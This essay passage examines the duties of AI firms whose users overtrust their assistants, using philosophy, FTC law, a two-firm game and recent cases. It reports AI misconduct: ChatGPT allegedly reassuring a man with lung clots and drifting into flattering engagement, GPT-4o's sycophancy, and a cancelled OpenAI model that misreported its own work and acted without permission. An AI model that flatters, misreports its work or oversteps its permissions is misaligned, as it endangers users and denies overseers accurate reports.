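A more common complication is that one subscription covers many questions. Suppose a woman asks 100 questions a month at 2 each. On 80 of them she gains 3 after paying. The other 20 are difficult questions that she would take to an accountant if she knew the assistant's record on them, and she loses 4 on each. She gains 160 overall, so the firm can truthfully say that its product benefits her. Many real users are probably in this position. But the firm earns 40 from the 20 questions on which she lost, and she would have gained 240 if it had told her which ones to take elsewhere. Her overall gain is a good reason to sell her the subscription, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about the assistant's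 record on the difficult questions.

### An argument for correcting users

These ideas suggest the following argument.

1. The firm knows that users trust its product too much.
2. Some of its gain depends on their mistake.
3. It can correct the mistake cheaply.
4. If it doesn't, users will suffer serious losses.
5. Therefore, the firm must correct the mistake or give up the gain.

A developer could deny knowing that users overtrust its assistant. The assistant handles thousands of tasks, and the developer can't measure what people believe about each one. It might learn from a survey that six users in ten overestimate the assistant without learning which six. But a firm that doesn't know about some tasks can still know about others. In January OpenAI reported that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, according to *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment*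 (2026), a Reuters story published by ARY News. A company that gets health questions from that many people should find out how good its answers are and how far people believe them. If the duty applied only to firms that knew, firms would benefit from not looking, so the premise should also cover what a firm could easily have found out.

A firm could also deny that its gain depends on the mistake, since at a price of 2 it would keep every customer who understood the correction. But that makes its silence harder to defend, because it could correct the mistake without losing sales. The firm has to correct the mistake whether or not its sales depend on overtrust, but if they do, it also has to accept losing those sales.

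If a firm's gain depends on a customer's mistake, correcting the mistake costs the firm that gain. The argument that correction is cheap therefore works only if we leave these lost sales out of the cost. That seems reasonable, because customers would have refused to buy had they known the facts, and most of them were worse off for buying. Profit from a mistake is a poor reason not to correct it. The expense of testing, writing and displaying a warning does count.

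Warnings also slow people down, and people ignore them. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found in 2014 that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. A firm could reasonably ask why it should clutter its product with text that almost nobody reads.

Warnings work better inside the answers than in small print. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. The evidence against small print is therefore a reason to put warnings where people will see them and to save them for answers that are likely to be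 wrong.

A more serious worry is that warnings will scare people away from a useful product. At a price of 2, a user who overtrusts the tax assistant gains 0.5 per question. If a warning persuades her to check the answers, she gains 3.5. If it scares her off, she gains nothing. So even if a warning drove away five overtrusting users for each one it persuaded to check, the six together would be slightly better off. But well-informed users already check and gain 3.5, so each one who leaves loses more than the extra 3 that a newly careful user gains. A crude warning to everyone could easily do more harm than good, especially in medicine, where some people have no other source of advice. This is a reason to make warnings accurate and well aimed, and a firm that has never tested any can't assume that all of them would do harm.

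Finally, many losses from overtrust are minor. If people trust an assistant too much about which film to watch, a few will waste an evening, and the firm doesn't need to interrupt them with accuracy figures. The argument applies mainly to health, money, law and safety. It is less clear how it applies to small losses spread across very large numbers of people. A firm that costs each of a million customers £3 has taken £3 million in total, although no customer has lost much.

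### Scanlon's principles

Even if all four premises are true, someone might ask why the firm has to act. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers one of the best-developed answers. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a proposed principle, we compare the objections that different people would have to it.

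His seventh chapter, on promises, includes two principles that seem relevant. Under the principle of due care, we must be careful not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what we will do, if we have good reason to think they would suffer significant loss by relying on them. Under the principle of loss prevention, if we have already led someone to form an expectation, intentionally or negligently, we must take reasonable steps to prevent such a loss. We don't always have to do what the person expected, because a timely warning may be enough.

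Both principles concern expectations about a person's own conduct, but it seems reasonable to extend them to beliefs about a product, such as the belief that software is right 95% of the time. People need to be able to plan around what others lead them to expect, just as much when they buy a product as when someone agrees to meet them. Many beliefs about a product are also partly beliefs about its maker. Someone who relies on an assistant's medical answers probably assumes that the company tested them, and someone who uses the holiday assistant assumes that its maker hasn't sold the recommendation.

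A bigger difficulty is that both principles apply only to people who led someone to form the expectation. If newspapers rather than the firm created the overtrust, neither principle requires the firm to say anything.

Other principles of Scanlon's don't depend on who caused the problem. In his fifth chapter, he argues that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone if we can do so with only a slight or moderate sacrifice. He also thinks it is wrong to withhold, out of mere indifference, information that would save someone a great deal of time and effort in pursuing her life's main project. These principles apply to a firm that knows of a dangerous mistake and could correct it with a sentence, but they don't require it to correct every small misunderstanding.

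A developer also soon begins to contribute to users' overtrust itself. The farmer in *Smith v Hughes* handed over a sample and kept quiet, but an assistant regularly talks to its users. Once it confidently answers a question that the developer knows it often gets wrong, the developer is helping to create the expectation that its answers are reliable. The principles of due care and loss prevention then apply, even if the user first formed that expectation from a newspaper.

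Due care protects only reasonable expectations, so it gives no claim to a man who decides that an assistant is infallible because it guessed his birthday. The principle of loss prevention doesn't explicitly require the belief to be reasonable, so it may protect him if the firm deliberately encouraged his belief. The duty to prevent very bad outcomes also applies whether or not he was sensible, just as a lifeguard has to throw a rope to a swimmer who ignored the red flag. An unreasonable user is therefore owed a warning when he is in obvious danger, but he has a much weaker claim to compensation or to a product redesigned around his mistake.

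### The user's own responsibility

Firms can reply that adults are responsible for their own decisions. Users know what is at stake for them and whether they can ask a doctor or an accountant, while the firm usually doesn't. Treating them as unable to judge for themselves is disrespectful, and careful users must put up with warnings meant for careless ones. *Caveat Usor*, whose title means "let the user beware", argues that people should never trust an AI system blindly, however well its makers designed it, because any judgement that something is trustworthy can be wrong.

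The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if others must not take advantage of anyone who is vulnerable, people have less reason to avoid becoming vulnerable. If AI firms had to pay for every mistake a user could have caught, some users would stop checking the output.

These are good reasons to expect some care from users, but what they can reasonably do depends on what they can see. *Caveat Usor* describes vigilance as a readiness to suspend trust when signs of malfunction appear, without constantly searching for them. A lawyer who cites a case without looking it up has skipped an easy check. But a wrong answer about a drug may look just like a right one to a patient, and users aren't careless for missing an error they had no sign of. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations.

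The point about incentives counts against compensation much more than against warnings. A company's promise to warn people about dangerous medical self-treatment does not encourage them to try it. Warnings also help users exercise the responsibility that firms want them to have. A firm that tells users to decide for themselves but withholds the information they need is seeking the benefits of their independence while allowing them little of it.

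### Four duties of different strength

Even if a firm has to do something about overtrust, the duty could be modest or very demanding.

| Duty | What the tax assistant's maker must do | Who has the best claim to it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to worsen overtrust | Avoid changes that make customers overestimate it more | Every user |
| To warn | Give the true accuracy where customers will notice it | Users who could suffer a serious loss |
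| To design for checking | Make mistakes quick and easy to find | Users who rely on it for important decisions |
| To act as a fiduciary | Put the customer's interests before its own sales | Users whom the assistant represents |

The duty not to worsen overtrust is the easiest to defend, because a firm can meet it without correcting anyone. The firm still has to test what users believe before and after each update.

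A duty to warn requires more of the firm, but the user still has to act on the warning. Making answers easier to check can help even if she ignores it. Suppose the tax assistant links each answer to the exact rule it relies on, which cuts the cost of checking from 3 to 1.5. The user still wrongly believes that the assistant is right 95% of the time, but she now expects 8 per question if she checks and 7.5 if she doesn't, so she checks. On average she gets 0.85 × 10 − 1.5 = 7, compared with 2.5 before. This seems the best remedy where a reliable source exists. It helps much less with advice about a marriage, because no link can verify that advice.

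A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, must act loyally in someone else's interests. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" towards the people whose data they hold. A similar duty for AI firms would cover advice as well as data. The tax assistant would have to send a customer to an accountant whenever that was better for her, even if the firm lost the sale, and the holiday assistant could not favour a hotel for money without the traveller's informed consent.

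Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) criticised Balkin's idea, arguing that the directors of a company funded by advertising already owe duties to its shareholders and can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. A subscription business has a milder version of this conflict. Joseph Heath, a philosopher of business ethics, denies that firms owe customers any fiduciary duties.

Whether the duty makes sense probably depends on what the AI assistant does. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish AI agents that act as a user's representative from those more like off-the-shelf tools. They compare agents with human advisers, whose obligations also vary. Lawyers must follow their profession's rules, while a personal assistant and an employer mostly settle the terms between themselves.

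A fiduciary duty suits an agent that negotiates a contract or manages savings for someone, because that person has handed over a decision and may never see the alternatives. It doesn't suit a program that drafts emails, which is more like a typewriter. Most assistants now do both kinds of work, so the duty may have to vary with the task. The holiday assistant would owe the traveller loyalty when choosing her hotel, but not when translating the menu.

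### Two lawsuits over medical advice

Scott Winters, a pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California court on July 22, 2026. He had been asking ChatGPT about dizzy spells. According to his complaint, as ARY News reported it, GPT-4o advised him in 2025 to limit his movement and stay at home. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it told him this was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with blood clots in his lungs, which nearly killed him. His doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused the clots.

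Winters also alleges that ChatGPT at first told him to consult a medical professional but eventually stopped, and that it used the language of Christian ministry to keep him engaged. He wants damages and a court order requiring ChatGPT to end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. He also wants the court to pause a ChatGPT health product, which lets users upload medical records, until outsiders have audited its safety. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) adds that the suit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

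OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never substitute for medical care. It also said that blaming chatbots for people's medical outcomes oversimplifies the problem and could keep useful tools from people who need them.

If Winters's account is accurate, the loss was as serious as a loss can be, and repeating the early advice to see a professional would have been easy. OpenAI's best argument is that the user bore responsibility himself, because ChatGPT had told him to see a professional and he knew he was talking to software. But a layman can't tell harmless tenderness from a blood clot. He asked about the symptom, as a vigilant person would, and got a reassuring answer. The claim that OpenAI exploited him is the weakest part of the case against it. Nothing in the reported allegations shows that its revenue depended on his mistake, so "failure of care" describes the case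 better.

If ChatGPT dropped its warnings and adopted a pastor's religious language, it added to his trust as they talked, so the firm created some of that trust itself. Ending the conversation, the remedy he wants, might leave a frightened person with nobody to ask. It would probably be better for ChatGPT to tell him to call an ambulance and refuse to discuss anything else until he had.

In another 2026 case, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI after her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A request to reduce epilepsy medication is itself a sign of serious risk, and is easier to recognise than an ambiguous symptom. A firm could therefore train its assistant to send such a user to her doctor without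 worrying much about false alarms. If the allegation is true, the argument for a duty is stronger here than it is for Winters.

The parents say that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. Accepting that claim would come close to imposing a fiduciary duty, since doctors have to put their patients' interests first. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor doesn't answer the complaint, which is about what ChatGPT did. But if every specific answer about a drug counted as practising medicine, firms might stop answering such questions, and people who use the answers sensibly would lose them. A narrower duty to recognise dangerous requests and refer people to a doctor would prevent much of the harm while keeping those answers available.

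### The American unfairness test

Even if a firm is wrong to exploit its users, it doesn't necessarily follow that the government should stop it. Wertheimer treated these as separate questions, and *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, which discusses sweatshops, raises the possibility that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing to do more good. Banning badly paid work, for example, may leave workers with no job. A rule that AI firms must correct overtrust carries less of this risk, because it would drive a product off the market only if too few people wanted it once they knew the facts.

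In American law, the FTC Act's ban on unfair practices can cover a seller that stays silent, because the commission doesn't have to show that anyone said anything false. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. In 1984, the commission ruled on International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel when the driver opened the fuel cap. It decided that the company's silence was not deceptive, but that failing to warn farmers adequately was unfair, because the injuries were severe and a warning would have cost little by comparison.

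The tax assistant's maker could fail this test even at a price of 2. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial injury, so the law is stricter here than Scanlon's principles about significant losses. Customers could avoid the loss by checking, but only if they had reason to think checking was worthwhile. The loss should be weighed only against the benefits of the firm's silence, such as a simpler screen and fewer frightened customers, because the firm could still sell the assistant with a warning.

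Only the government can enforce the FTC Act, so Winters can't sue under it, but his case shows where the test becomes difficult to apply. Clots in the lungs are plainly a substantial injury. OpenAI could argue that he might have avoided them by following ChatGPT's early advice to see a professional, and Winters could answer that its later reassurance gave him a reason not to. Health answers benefit many people, so a ban on them would be hard to defend. Dropping the warnings as a conversation goes on is much less clearly beneficial.

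In 2023, under chair Lina Khan, FTC staff applied these ideas to AI in the post *The Luring Test*. They warned that companies could use chatbots to tap into "unearned human trust", which they attributed partly to automation bias and partly to human-like design. They were concerned about firms that steer people, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions about money, health or work. That concern is close to the case of a firm that profits from trust it never set out to create.

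Firms should not treat that post as current policy. It was a staff statement that never had the force of law, and the commission's leadership has since changed. According to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*, the agency has removed at least three posts on AI by Khan's staff. Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994, so the test does not depend on any post.

The commission's more recent work on AI relies on the law against deception instead. The FTC took comments until July 31 on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company could break the law by designing its AI to pursue undisclosed aims, ideological or otherwise, that conflict with users' expectation of accurate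 and objective answers. Any disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what users expect.

This would seem to cover the holiday assistant that secretly favours a paying hotel. It would do little for a user who thinks the tax assistant makes fewer mistakes than it does, because the commission says that errors caused by technical limits generally don't raise the same concern. The statement would also have little legal force by itself. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes policy statements as the least binding of the commission's tools, and this one is only a proposal. For overtrust that a firm notices, profits from and does nothing about, the unfairness test remains the more promising part of the law.

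## How competition rewards firms for excess trust

A firm that corrects its users' overtrust may lose sales to rivals that don't. Suppose the tax assistant's maker starts telling customers that the software is right 85% of the time, and marks the answers it is unsure about. A rival sells software that is no more accurate but sounds certain about everything. A customer who tries both would need to know tax law to tell which gives more right answers, so she may well buy the one that sounds surer, explains its answers more smoothly and agrees with her.

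Experiments on what users like suggest the same, though none of them tracked paying customers switching between firms. A good accountant also sounds confident, so confidence isn't a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when it costs a firm less to make its product seem reliable than to make it reliable.

### A game with two firms

A game with invented numbers shows how firms can end up selling overconfident assistants even if they would all prefer to sell candid ones. Two firms sell equally accurate assistants, and each chooses whether to make its assistant candid or overconfident. The table gives firm A's profit, and firm B's profit is the same with the roles reversed.

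| | B is candid | B is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| A is candid | 5 | 2 |
| A is overconfident | 7 | 4 |

If B is candid, A earns 7 by being overconfident and 5 by being candid. If B is overconfident, A earns 4 by being overconfident and 2 by being candid. Overconfidence earns A an extra 2 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both choose overconfidence and earn 4 each, although they would earn 5 each if both were candid.

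It is also a small race to the bottom. If A abandons candour first, its profit rises to 7 and B's falls to 2. B then copies A, which brings its profit back up to 4. Neither firm will return to candour alone, because that would reduce its profit by 2.

Total profit falls from 10 to 8 when both firms are overconfident, perhaps because some customers lose money on wrong answers and stop using tax software. If overtrust instead brought in new customers or let both firms charge more, they might earn 6 each. The firms would then have no common interest in candour, and only their users would lose. In the original game, both firms should welcome a rule forcing them to be candid, but they should oppose it if overconfidence earned them 6 each.

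Now suppose an overconfident firm has to pay a penalty of 10 with probability *q*, or 10*q* on average. Overconfidence then earns 7 − 10*q* against a candid rival and 4 − 10*q* against an overconfident one, while candour still earns 5 and 2. Candour earns more in both cases when 10*q* is greater than 2, so a firm will be candid if it thinks the chance of paying the penalty is above one in five.

The threshold is the extra profit from overconfidence divided by the penalty. With a penalty of 4, *q* would have to exceed 0.5, and a penalty below 2 would never be enough.

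The penalty also has to fall more often on firms that exaggerate their accuracy than on candid ones. If candid firms pay it with probability *r*, *q* has to exceed *r* by more than 0.2. A court that made firms pay for every wrong answer, whether or not they had warned the user, would give them a reason to improve their accuracy but no reason to stop exaggerating it.

### What makes a penalty likely

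The penalty could be a fine, damages or the loss of customers, and *q* depends largely on whether anyone notices the mistakes. Suppose *q* is 0.6 for programming, where mistakes soon become apparent, and 0.05 for personal advice, where they often never do. Overconfidence brings in 2 in both cases, but it costs the firm an average of 6 in programming and only 0.5 in personal advice. A firm that sells one assistant for both purposes would therefore earn most by making it candid about programming and overconfident when it gives personal advice. Competition would then make assistants candid mainly on subjects where users could have found the mistakes themselves.

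Independent testers can find mistakes that customers can't, as they did with Workado's AI detector. Published tests also help a candid firm win customers on its record, so they reduce the extra profit from overconfidence as well as raising *q*. But firms can train their models to do well on tests they know about, and no test covers all the tasks people bring to a general assistant.

OpenAI supports California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors, and says it will work with other leading developers on common standards. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma should want such rules. They may also suit a large company because it can afford audits more easily than a small rival can. An audit of a model's dangers might not measure whether users trust its answers too much.

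Legal liability affects both the chance of a penalty and its size. The damages in the Air Canada case were far too small to change how a large company designs a product. The penalties Florida wants from OpenAI could be very large if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

Repeat business helps if a subscriber discovers that her assistant misled her, because she can cancel, whereas a one-off buyer has already paid. Firms that compete for years may also restrain each other. In the game, a firm that switches to overconfidence gains 2 in the first month. If its rival copies it, the firm loses 1 in every later month, so its net gain is zero after three months and it then falls behind. A patient firm might therefore stay candid, but a manager with a target to meet this month might not.

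### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Its standard tests had mostly gone well. It had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing them with everyone else. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that users given the update preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. Return rates had by then become an important measure of ChatGPT's success.

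Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected to the new version. Its members thought it was too inclined to keep conversations going and praised users too extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The two accounts of this objection differ. In an explanation published a week later, OpenAI said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. The difference matters for judging the company because managers would have known more about the risk if they had heard that the model flattered people than if they had heard only that it felt slightly off.

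Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a soggy cereal café was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI decided to withdraw the update within two days of completing its release. It said the release was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to its testers. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to explain each update's known limitations. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when users in a trial liked the model.

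Developers have been able to test for sycophancy since 2022, when Anthropic developed a test, but fixing the problem is harder. Experts told Fortune that sycophancy affects the whole industry and that fixing it would probably require substantial changes to how developers train models.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI replaced the withdrawn version with an earlier one from March that was also sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose the March version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often flattery caused a crisis, as some of the people may already have been ill. But the sequence fits the game well, because users spotted the most ridiculous flattery and OpenAI removed it in days, while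 a subtler version that drew less ridicule became the default again.

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users complained that it was cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals for the company included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

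That message is the closest thing to direct evidence that competition penalizes restraint. OpenAI had made its product less flattering, some users liked it less, and a senior manager linked their reaction to pressure from rivals. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looks at return rates because a return shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but a return rate can't show whether ChatGPT helped a user or flattered them.

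### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI made the opposite choice in September 2026. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

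The model wrote better than earlier ones and was better at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that, compared with its predecessor, it more often misreported to users what it had or hadn't done and more often went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

Misreporting leads directly to overtrust. Someone who gives an AI agent a long task often has little besides the agent's own report by which to judge the work. If the agent reports that it has checked every figure in a set of accounts when it has checked only half, she will rely on the other half without good reason.

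In the two-firm game with no penalty, OpenAI would have released the model, because customers notice better writing more easily than a false report. Ethics Unwrapped, a business ethics programme at the University of Texas, argued in early 2025 that commercial incentives were overwhelming AI companies' stated principles. The cancellation is good evidence that commercial incentives don't always override those principles.

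OpenAI may still have had commercial reasons. An agent that exceeds its instructions often leaves evidence, such as a deleted file or an unwanted purchase, so *q* is probably higher for this fault than for flattery. Zeff notes that reports of AI systems going rogue had appeared all summer, which must have made customers more watchful. OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting. It had released another new model, GPT-6 Astra, that same month, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests on that later model, has a section on deception. OpenAI acted as it had promised to in 2025, but outsiders can't tell how far it did so on principle rather than for commercial reasons.

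Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August over safety concerns, although not all of its rivals had slowed down first. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough for it to continue. A firm that believed its rivals' behaviour left it no choice but to continue would not have paused. But OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported criticism of this provision in April 2025.

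The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both joined calls for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. Two firms in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for restraint, since each is better off if both hold back.

### Whether more competition makes manipulation worse

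The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* argues that encouraging competition, a common way for governments to help consumers, can backfire when firms profit from influencing people against their own interests. Its main example is advertising that targets people using their personal data. According to the UK's competition authority, firms that give up this advertising earn around 70% less revenue, so even those that would like to respect privacy are under pressure to use it. A new rival to TikTok and Instagram would also try to keep people watching. The article concludes that competition helps users only once the law has aligned firms' interests with theirs, for example by banning manipulative design and making privacy the default.

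The number of firms might affect how tempting it is to be overconfident. Suppose 100 customers are divided equally among candid firms, and a firm that becomes overconfident wins half of each rival's customers. That firm grows from 50 customers to 75 if there are two firms, and from 10 to 55 if there are ten. The temptation is much greater with ten firms because rivals start with more of the customers.

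However, the same arithmetic applies to reliability if customers can see it. A firm that halved its error rate and could prove it might also go from 10 customers to 55. This is why others expect competition to reward reliable products. Rivals have a motive to expose each other's mistakes, and large business customers can test products themselves before they buy. The court in the US case over Google's search monopoly called Google's and Microsoft's addition of generative AI to search "perhaps the clearest example of competition advancing quality".

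Competition also limits how much a firm can charge a user who overtrusts its system. In the worked example, a firm without rivals could charge the overtrusting user 6 per question, which leaves her worse off. Competition might bring the price down to 2, which would leave her slightly better off, though just as mistaken. A monopoly therefore doesn't protect users from overtrust, because although it has no rivals to take customers from, it can profit more from each customer's mistake.

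Neither view is right about all products. Competition gives firms more reason to improve whatever customers can observe, which may be accuracy in a coding tool and warmth in a companion app. The Institute for New Economic Thinking has a strong case where advertising pays for the product and users can't check what they get, but a much weaker one for software that companies test before buying.

### Whether moral AI can survive competition

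Even visible restraint might not last. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems without strong moral constraints may have a competitive advantage, because they can behave well when it is useful and still take profitable actions that constrained systems can't. Ao and Wu reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026).

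In their economic model, people meet in random pairs and use AI agents to deal with each other. Each side can cooperate or cheat. Some people are selfish and always cheat if they can. Others are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they think the other side probably will. Nobody can see anyone else's type. Each person chooses between a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which can do either. The other side sees this choice.

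Ao and Wu illustrate the model with a numerical example. Two people who cooperate get 3 each, and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, which is worth another 3 to them. In the example, 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, they are too few to trust one another, so everyone cheats and gets 1.

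When a moral AI becomes available, 70% of the cooperators adopt it, and the other cooperators respond by cooperating with them. Everyone gains materially, but selfish people gain most because they can cheat anyone whose AI has to cooperate. Users of the moral AI now get 1.2 on average, and selfish people get 2.12.

Ao and Wu assume that types with higher material payoffs become more common over time. The share of cooperators therefore falls, and so does demand for the moral AI. With these numbers, the decline stops when cooperators make up one-sixth of the population, and by then nobody uses the moral AI. The result still holds if people sometimes fail to see which AI the other side is using, or if the moral AI occasionally fails to prevent cheating.

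The model's results change most when people may refuse to deal with each other. In one equilibrium, or stable pattern of choices, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. But other equilibria still favour the selfish, so the right to refuse doesn't guarantee a good result.

Ao and Wu model people choosing AI agents to deal with one another, not firms being candid with their customers, and they assume that people's preferences change in response to material success, which could take generations. Their model is therefore weak evidence about what AI companies will do in the next few years, but it identifies a second obstacle to candour. Candour loses in the two-firm game because customers can't see it, whereas the constraint in Ao and Wu's model loses even though everyone can see it, because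 its users can't avoid the people who take advantage of them. A hospital that bought AI only from independently tested suppliers would be using something like the right to refuse, and enough buyers like that could make candour profitable.

### What large companies disclose about overreliance

Buyers can judge a firm by its candour only if the firm discloses something. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. One of these was overreliance and unsafe use, which includes people trusting AI too much or becoming emotionally dependent on it.

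Only 6% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged this risk, compared with 41% for discrimination. Saeri and colleagues estimate that about 1.5% of the 1,000 largest did, with a margin of error from 0.6% to 5.5%. None of the top 100 acknowledged the risk that competition leads developers to release unsafe systems, although AI experts the researchers surveyed in a related study rated it among the most severe.

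These figures are weak evidence about companies that sell AI assistants to the public. Most of the companies in the sample only use AI, and several leading developers were left out because they weren't listed on a stock exchange. Whether a company mentions a risk also doesn't reliably show whether it is managing that risk. Still, the low figures are what we would expect from the two-firm game. The first company to announce that customers trust its assistant too much might look worse than rivals with the same problem, so each has a reason to wait for the others.

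A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage, because every company would have to report. Saeri and colleagues cite the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after a rule required them to report those emissions. Overtrust would be harder to report than emissions, because a company would have to measure both what its users believe and how often its product is right.

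## Whether competition justifies or excuses the conduct

When a firm loses customers to a rival that flatters them, it has a commercial reason to flatter its own. It might also claim a moral defence, either a justification or an excuse. A justification shows that an act was not wrong, while an excuse reduces the blame for an act that was wrong. Someone who breaks a car window to rescue a baby from the heat is justified. A clerk who helps to cheat a customer because his boss has threatened to sack him still does wrong, but we blame him less than the boss. The customer still has a complaint against the clerk, which a justification would have removed.

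### Business as poker

In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, published in the Harvard Business Review in 1968, the American writer Albert Carr compared business to poker. Nobody thinks worse of a poker player for bluffing a friend who holds a better hand, because bluffing is part of the game, and Carr thought the same of most bluffing in business. He wrote that the "ethics of business are game ethics, different from the ethics of religion" (quoted in Lee, *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). He also thought that anyone in business who refused to bluff would be at a serious disadvantage.

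The comparison works best for professionals who bargain with each other. Suppose an AI company is buying computing power and says it can't pay more than $50 million, though it would pay $60 million. The seller probably expects this and may be doing the same. Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021), objects that anyone who exempts business negotiators from the usual rules about lying has to explain what makes their case special. Strudler, in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, replies that the two sides have knowingly taken the risk of being deceived, which can be enough in a fair setting even though they haven't consented to the deception.

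Ordinary users of an AI assistant are in a different position. Theology of Work, a Christian resource on working life, points out that bluffing seems acceptable only on the assumption that everyone knows it may occur. Carr said that poker calls for distrust of the other players, but a user who overtrusts her assistant has too little distrust and may not know that she is in a game. She also can't gain anything by bluffing the assistant in return.

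### A market without morality

The philosopher David Gauthier offered a more rigorous reason for leaving morality out of business. In *No Need for Morality* (1982), he treats morality as a restraint on self-interest, which we need because people often end up worse off when everyone pursues their own interests freely. This doesn't happen in a perfectly competitive market. Economists can prove that once everyone in such a market has made the best deals available, nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. Each person also gets back the value of what she contributes. Morality therefore has nothing to correct, and any restraint would only help some people at the expense of others. Gauthier calls the perfect market a "morally free zone" in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

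But a market is perfect only if deals don't affect outsiders, nobody uses force or fraud, and people know what they are producing and exchanging. Customers who think that an assistant is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 85% don't know what they are buying. Gauthier himself criticised earlier defenders of free markets for supposing that real markets were nearly perfect. He held that moral constraints apply wherever a market fails, so an AI firm can't use his argument to defend profits from overtrust.

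### Defences that are easy to confuse

Lawyers, politicians and business people often defend harmful conduct by saying that their roles require it. Applbaum's *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000) sorts these defences into pairs of similar claims. His own example is a campaign strategist who smears an opponent and deceives the voters. He argues that in each pair, one claim may be true but justifies little, while the other would justify a great deal but is false. Here are four of the pairs, adapted to a firm that makes its assistant sound more reliable than it is.

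| May be true, but justifies little | Would justify much, but is false |
|---|---|
| Users expect AI firms to exaggerate | Users consent to it |
| The rules of the industry allow it | Fairness to everyone involved allows it |
| It does more good than harm overall | Nobody is worse off and some people are better off |
| If we don't do it, someone else will | If we don't do it, someone else will do something worse |

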